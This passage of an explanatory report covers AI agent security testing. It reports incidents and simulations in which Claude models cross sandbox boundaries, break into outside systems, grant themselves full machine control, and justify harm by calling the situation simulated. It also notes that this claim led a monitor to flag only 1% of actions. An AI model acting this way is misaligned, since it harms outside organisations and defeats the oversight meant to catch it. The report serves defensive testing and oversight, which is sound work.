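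In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had reason to think everything they found was simulated. Anthropic has since revised this view and now finds two forms of misalignment in the transcripts: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

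The revision rests partly on experiments in which researchers edited what a model had read at some point in a transcript and reran it from there. More signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited reruns and 67% of those with added proof that the company was real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but had hardly taken into account whether it had permission.

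Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness blocked the command. It tried seven more times to give up, and also broke into another organisation's system. A working stop command might have prevented the harm without any change to the model.

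Both layers failed, as they did at OpenAI. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails.

### Tests that tempt a model to escape

Anthropic then built simulations in which a model could finish its task only by breaking the rules. One was a hacking exercise with no solution within its stated limits. The other covered ordinary software engineering, data work and system operations, in tasks that required the model to probe or cross the boundary of its sandbox.

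| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models in both tests, but Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in the second. Newer models do clearly better at the sandbox boundary. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

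A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board with instructions from other agents. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that reward hacking in training contributed to the July attack, although the simulated exploits were much simpler than the real ones.

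These simulations measure how willing a model is to break the rules, not whether it could find unknown flaws in a real sandbox, as the agents at OpenAI did. Willingness matters more when many agents run at once. If 1,200 agents faced similar temptations, about 180 would still try to cross the boundary at Opus 5's 15% rate.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so its test score would understate the risk. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers about the real incident depended partly on who it thought would read them. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its replies.

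Suspecting that a situation is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. In every run of Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise where a model took a severely harmful action, the model also said that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its severely harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Because the exercise was in fact a simulation, Anthropic hesitates to treat such runs as evidence of what the models would do to real people.

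But Mythos 5 gave the same justification when it attacked real systems, where it was wrong. If a model can't reliably recognise a simulation, being willing to do harm only in simulations doesn't protect outsiders. An evaluator can't fully separate the two explanations by reading the model's reasoning, because Anthropic's evidence suggests that the reasoning was biased towards continuing.

The same reasoning can mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident because the model repeatedly said it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When researchers removed those statements and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

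### What carries over to products

These rates come from test settings and can't be transferred to products. The developers had switched off safeguards, the models had instructions to attack something, and many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Some agents at OpenAI could also work for days. In OpenAI's later test, the ChatGPT harness and system prompt cut attacks on outside infrastructure more than 100-fold.

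Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents the company disclosed in July. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal hacking exercise.

Some evidence suggests that models can behave this way without hacking instructions, although Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The simulated tasks at the sandbox boundary were ordinary technical work, and Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of them. At OpenAI, the first known attempt to break into Artifactory came from an agent whose task was to complete a spreadsheet. Another agent was told to give a post on a local website a particular timestamp. It found no setting for this, so it gave itself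 full control of the machine to make the change.

Most products won't have an agent as persistent as OpenAI's research model, but many have a service with wider access than the agents that use it. Suppose the purchasing assistant can't open a supplier's contract but may use a file-conversion service that can read the whole contract folder. A model that keeps trying to finish its task could use the service to convert the contract, and the limits on the assistant's own account wouldn't stop it.

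## How much system security testing can a robust model replace?

A company that buys an assistant built on a robust model can skip some security testing, mostly repeated attempts to trick the model with planted text. It still has to test its own permissions, credentials and logs. For example, if the assistant uses a file-conversion service, someone at the company could find out in an afternoon whether that service opens contracts that the assistant can't. The model's prompt-injection scores wouldn't show this, because the developer who measured them has never seen the service. A robust model can also make some faults in permissions, credentials and logs harder to notice.

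### Six faults in one product

Suppose the company rents its assistant from a vendor with many customers, and the product has six faults. Three groups of testers look for them. Model red-teamers attack the model alone, with simulated tools. Penetration testers attack the servers, accounts and network but, as in a conventional test, don't plant text for the model to read. Whole-product testers attack the finished assistant through everything it reads, with its real model, harness and permissions. The table shows which faults each group could find, based on what it can reach.

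| Fault | Model red teaming | Penetration test | Whole-product test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token: a former contractor's copy still opens the mail server | No | Yes, if testers may try a leaked token | No, because the thief bypasses the assistant |
| Shared data: some searches return another customer's files | No | Yes, with accounts at two customers | Yes, with accounts at two customers |
| Over-broad tool: the mail tool opens every mailbox | No | Partly, because the access may look intended | Only if the model uses the extra access |
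| Planted instruction: a supplier's email asks for bank details | Yes, as a success rate | No | Yes, including whether the details get out |
| Unsafe default: new installations send mail outside without approval | No | Often, in a review of settings | Yes, if testers install the product as a customer would |
| Missing log: the harness keeps no record of tool calls | No | Only if testers ask the defenders what they saw | Only if testers check the records afterwards |

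A better model changes three of these eighteen cells. Both groups that plant instructions will succeed less often, which reflects a real fall in risk. The third change is less welcome because whole-product testers will miss the over-broad mail tool more often. They notice it only when the model uses it, and a better model uses it less.

Suppose testers send 200 poisoned emails to see whether any will make the assistant open the director's mailbox. If each email works 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. If a more robust model cuts that rate to 0.2%, the chance falls to 33%, and the testers would need about 1,500 emails to raise it to 95%. These figures treat the attempts as independent, which overstates the chance of a success. The mail tool has the same permissions in both cases, but testers with the more robust model will probably report that they found nothing.

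### Replacing the model with a hostile script

Testers can avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. David C writes that when a model can call tools, the impact of prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. He doesn't describe a test, but testers can create that situation by replacing the model with a short program. The harness receives tool calls as text, so it processes the program's calls just as it would the model's. Muruaga's test of a session monitor used the same idea when it inserted the attacker's call as if the model had obeyed.

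For the purchasing assistant, the testers would first build a copy of the product with the same harness, network rules and permissions. They would fill it with invented mail, including fake bank details that are easy to recognise. They would then list the outcomes the company wants to rule out, such as an outsider receiving those details. The script would attempt each outcome through every tool that might produce it, alone and in sequence with others. After each attempt, the testers would check the outside mailbox, because the harness's report may be wrong, and check whether the log recorded the call.

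The script can also test timing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five allied security agencies, warns about systems that check permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker keep using an outdated "allow" decision. To test for this fault, the script opens the contract folder, waits while an administrator withdraws the permission, and tries to open it again.

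The script's main advantage over attacks through the real model is that it makes every call on the list in every run. In a March 2026 submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Testers who attack a well-behaved model might never see it do that, but a script can do it on the first run. The results also remain valid if the vendor changes the model, provided nothing else changes.

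Some tool calls will succeed even though the company's policy forbids them, and these are faults to fix. Others, such as sending the warehouse manager a false delivery date, will succeed because the policy permits them, so the company has to rely on the model to refuse. A list of both kinds shows where the model's resistance to attack matters and where it is only a backup.

The script can't show how likely a real model is to make any of these calls, so the company needs other evidence to rank the risks. It also covers only the cases its author thought of. Anthropic's submission describes an agent that is barred from the HR system but works out people's salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. Because the agent is allowed to read each of those sources, a script that tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

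A capable model told to misuse the tools would explore more widely than a script, as OpenAI's agents did when they found new ways through the package service. But its runs would vary, so a run that found no successful attacks would be weaker evidence that the product is secure than the same result from a script. A company could use a model to discover attacks and then add the successful ones to the script. Both kinds of test should run in an isolated copy of the product, given what happened when other agents had internet access during hacking exercises.

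Replacing the model with a script can also make a product look less safe than it is. Some of Anthropic's classifiers read the model's internal activity, which a script doesn't have. Other safeguards read the tool calls and will still work. Testers can run the script once with all learned safeguards off, to see what the enforced controls stop alone, and again with the safeguards that still work turned on. Approval prompts need a separate study with real employees, because the script can trigger a prompt but can't show whether anyone reads it.

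A stolen token or an unprotected database never involves the assistant, so the hostile script doesn't replace a penetration test either.

### Tests of finished products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025), from Microsoft's red team, advises testers to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it. In one of its cases, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, which let an attacker upload a crafted file and make the server send requests to internal addresses. The models in those products are now old, but a newer model wouldn't have fixed this flaw because it was in FFmpeg.

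Practice seems to have changed slowly since then. Anthropic told NIST that most security evaluation still focuses on the model, even though the harness and its surroundings determine how much damage a failure can do. It added that companies deploying agents often ask how well a model resists injection but not what would happen if an injection succeeded. Anthropic sells models and builds products around them, so its criticism applies to much of its own published testing.

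Large comparisons of finished products are rare, and a prominent one from 2026, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored 100 agents without attacking them. It rated how many ways an attacker could reach each agent, how much damage the agent could do, and what defences it had. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) covers the review under a headline claiming that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document", but doesn't describe anyone sending the agents such a document.

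The 11% is the share of agents that combine high exposure with strong defences. It isn't a pass rate either, because an agent with little exposure would be excluded however safe it was. The review is still useful for deciding what to test first, since it rated coding agents and computer-use agents as the riskiest. But finding out whether a given product would leak its customers' files requires attacking that product.

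### What official and industry guidance asks for

None of the main guidance treats a robust model as a substitute for testing the system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which include the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, ask for both regular penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at agents' behaviour. They also want organisations to evaluate agents at different levels of autonomy and with different tools, models and access, and to check regularly whether an agent can get past its own safeguards.

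The same agencies doubt that current tests are good enough. They write that many evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". They therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad access. That advice rules out an assistant that reads mail about bank details, whatever its test results. Many companies have clearly chosen not to follow it, and the guidance gives them little help in deciding how much testing would make up for the added risk.

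Industry bodies are more accepting of wide access but no more precise about tests. The Frontier Model Forum wants continuous reassessment of safeguards through "rigorous evaluation", but acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or methods of adversarial testing. It also says guidance should address each party according to the layers it controls. The model's developer would test resistance to injection, and the company deploying the agent would manage sandboxes, permissions and audit logs. This division is sensible, but a fault like the over-broad mail tool can go unfixed if the vendor assumes that each customer will narrow the permissions and the customer assumes that the vendor already has.

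OWASP (2025), a community project best known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a list of the top ten security risks for agents in December 2025. The risks include hijacking of an agent's goals, misuse of legitimate tools, and abuse of identity and privilege. The list deliberately covers the two layers together because real attacks combine them. For example, OWASP describes leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope, which injection testing would not reveal. The list does not prescribe a test for each risk, so a company still has to build something like the coverage table for its own product.

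NIST has been gathering opinions on whether agents need their own security rules. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that the most common position, held by Amazon, Microsoft and several other respondents, is that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. This agreement shows what respondents want from NIST, not that existing tests catch agents' failures, and some respondents would bear the cost of any new rules.

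The detailed advice is late. NIST is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. In May 2026, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), NIST expected to publish a draft for agents between late summer and early autumn. But NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on October 20, still lists single agents and groups of agents among its proposed topics. The only draft text it offers is an outline for predictive AI. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI in general.)

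### What bug bounties pay for

Companies also rely on outsiders to find faults, and the rules of a bug bounty determine which faults they report. OpenAI has two programmes, which roughly separate alignment from system security. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts serious risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, including an attacker's text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent. SecurityBrief UK reports that flaws that let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions belong in its existing Security Bug Bounty. The safety programme excludes jailbreaks with no clear safety or abuse impact, such as those that only make a model use rude language.

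If an email with malicious instructions got an assistant to read the director's mailbox, the hijacking would belong in OpenAI's safety bug bounty and the excessive permission in its security bug bounty. OpenAI's teams can pass reports between the two programmes, so the researcher doesn't have to classify the fault correctly. If a company paid only for conventional vulnerabilities, a lack of reports about hijacked agents would be little evidence that its agents couldn't be hijacked.

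The word "reliably" also matters, because an attack that works once in 500 attempts may not count as reliable, even though a criminal could send it to millions of inboxes. As models improve, more of the remaining attacks will probably be ones that rarely succeed.

Some bounties cover almost nothing except the model's refusals. In OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), researchers looked for one universal jailbreak that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. A company could learn from the outcome how well those refusals held, but not whether one customer could see another's files.

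### The case for testing less

Testing takes money and time that the company could spend on repairs. The best candidate for cuts is the customer's own general testing for prompt injection. Suppose a customer can afford to test 100 planted emails, and each has a 0.2% chance of success. There is an 82% chance that none will work, and if none do, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The developer and its partners have already run thousands of attempts, so the customer's small test adds almost nothing to the estimate. The customer could instead spend those days running a hostile script, which would settle whether the assistant can open the director's mailbox.

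A small injection test is still worth keeping because the developer measured the model in a different harness with a different system prompt, and those can change its behaviour greatly. A hundred attacks can reveal a serious problem, though they are too few to confirm a very low success rate.

Companies can skip more testing for products with little access. Anthropic argues that the amount of protection should depend on what an agent can reach, so an agent confined to a scratch folder needs less than one that can change live systems. If an attacker completely took over an assistant that reads only the public product catalogue and writes drafts for an employee to edit, the employee would get a bad draft. The company could reasonably skip most injection testing for this product, even with a weak model, because low access limits the damage. It would first have to confirm that access is that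 low, but the hostile script needed to check this is short for a product with one tool and no credentials.

That judgement can go out of date even if the assistant doesn't change. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented scenarios, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start to rely on the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access to contracts and payments. Similarly, if another agent began placing orders from the catalogue assistant's drafts, a bad draft could cost money.

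Another argument for less testing is that some controls interfere with useful work. The Frontier Model Forum notes that withdrawing each permission after use would disrupt recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. A company with a robust model might leave that permission in place, or stop requiring approval for messages between colleagues, and would then have fewer controls to test. Those are legitimate choices, but each one adds to what a hijacked model could do, so somebody should rerun the script and accept the longer list of harmful calls that now succeed.

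Anthropic also observed in March that most attackers could still make more money from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents. This supports spending less of the security budget on exotic injection attacks and more on passwords, stolen tokens and unpatched servers. Anthropic expects this to change as companies give agents access to more valuable data.

With a robust model, a company can run fewer hand-written injection attacks and repeat them less often against parts of the product that haven't changed. Where the model has little access, it can cut much further. It has no comparable reason to cut tests of separation between customers, what each credential gives access to, default settings, or whether the logs are good enough to reconstruct an incident, because the model's resistance doesn't affect whether those faults exist. A company with a limited budget may still have to choose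 among these tests, but the model's score is a poor guide to which ones to keep.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the product as it was when tested. Repeating every test after each update would be wasteful, so it makes sense to choose tests based on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New model or system prompt | The small injection test and a check of default settings | Resistance can fall, and defaults can differ between models |
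| New tool | The hostile script, including combinations with older tools | The tool may give data a new way out |
| Wider permission | The hostile script and a direct test of the credential | A hijacked model or a thief can now do more |
| New data source | Planted text in that source and a check of whose data it returns | New people can put text in front of the model |
| New harness or remote service | The hostile script and a check of the logs | An update may remove a check or stop recording calls |

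The first row matters even when the new model is better overall. Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and saw its agent's resistance to injection fall from 94% to 71%, which made successful attacks nearly five times as common. Zang attributes the fall to the newer model following instructions more literally, including those in retrieved documents. The customer recovered by adding an output classifier, tightening limits on tools and revising the system prompt.

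This is one customer's experience with models that are now old, and Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes testing software. But the drop was large enough for a small test to catch. Of 100 attacks, the customer would have expected about six to succeed before the upgrade and 29 after it. Newer models can regress too, as Mythos 5 had worse browser results than Mythos Preview.

Switching models can also change a setting in the system layer. Zang notes that default content filters on Google's Gemini models varied between generations, with some newer models blocking nothing unless the customer set a threshold. A company that relied on the old default could lose a safeguard without editing its own settings. Zang advises customers to specify an exact model version instead of accepting the latest, so that they upgrade only when they have time to test the new version.

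Customers can't fix the version of every tool their agents use. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it, and the agent can't tell. Locally installed tools stay at a version the user can inspect. A company may never learn that a remote tool has changed and needs retesting, so it needs to run some checks on a schedule. A hostile script suits these checks because it takes few resources to run and gives a clear result for each call.

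After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test the security of its research environments regularly. The tools are meant to find weaknesses across software, supporting services and configuration instead of relying on tests of individual controls. OpenAI's existing security teams are doing the first assessments, and it wants to move towards agents that attack the environment continuously. It is also adding automated probes to check that its controls work as intended. This work is still in progress and doesn't cover customers' products.

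The July escape shows why OpenAI might want to test its systems with attackers that adapt. On July 6, the rebuilt package service blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses. Repeating those requests every hour might not have revealed the remaining danger, because the agents later escaped through a flaw that nobody had known to include in a scripted test.
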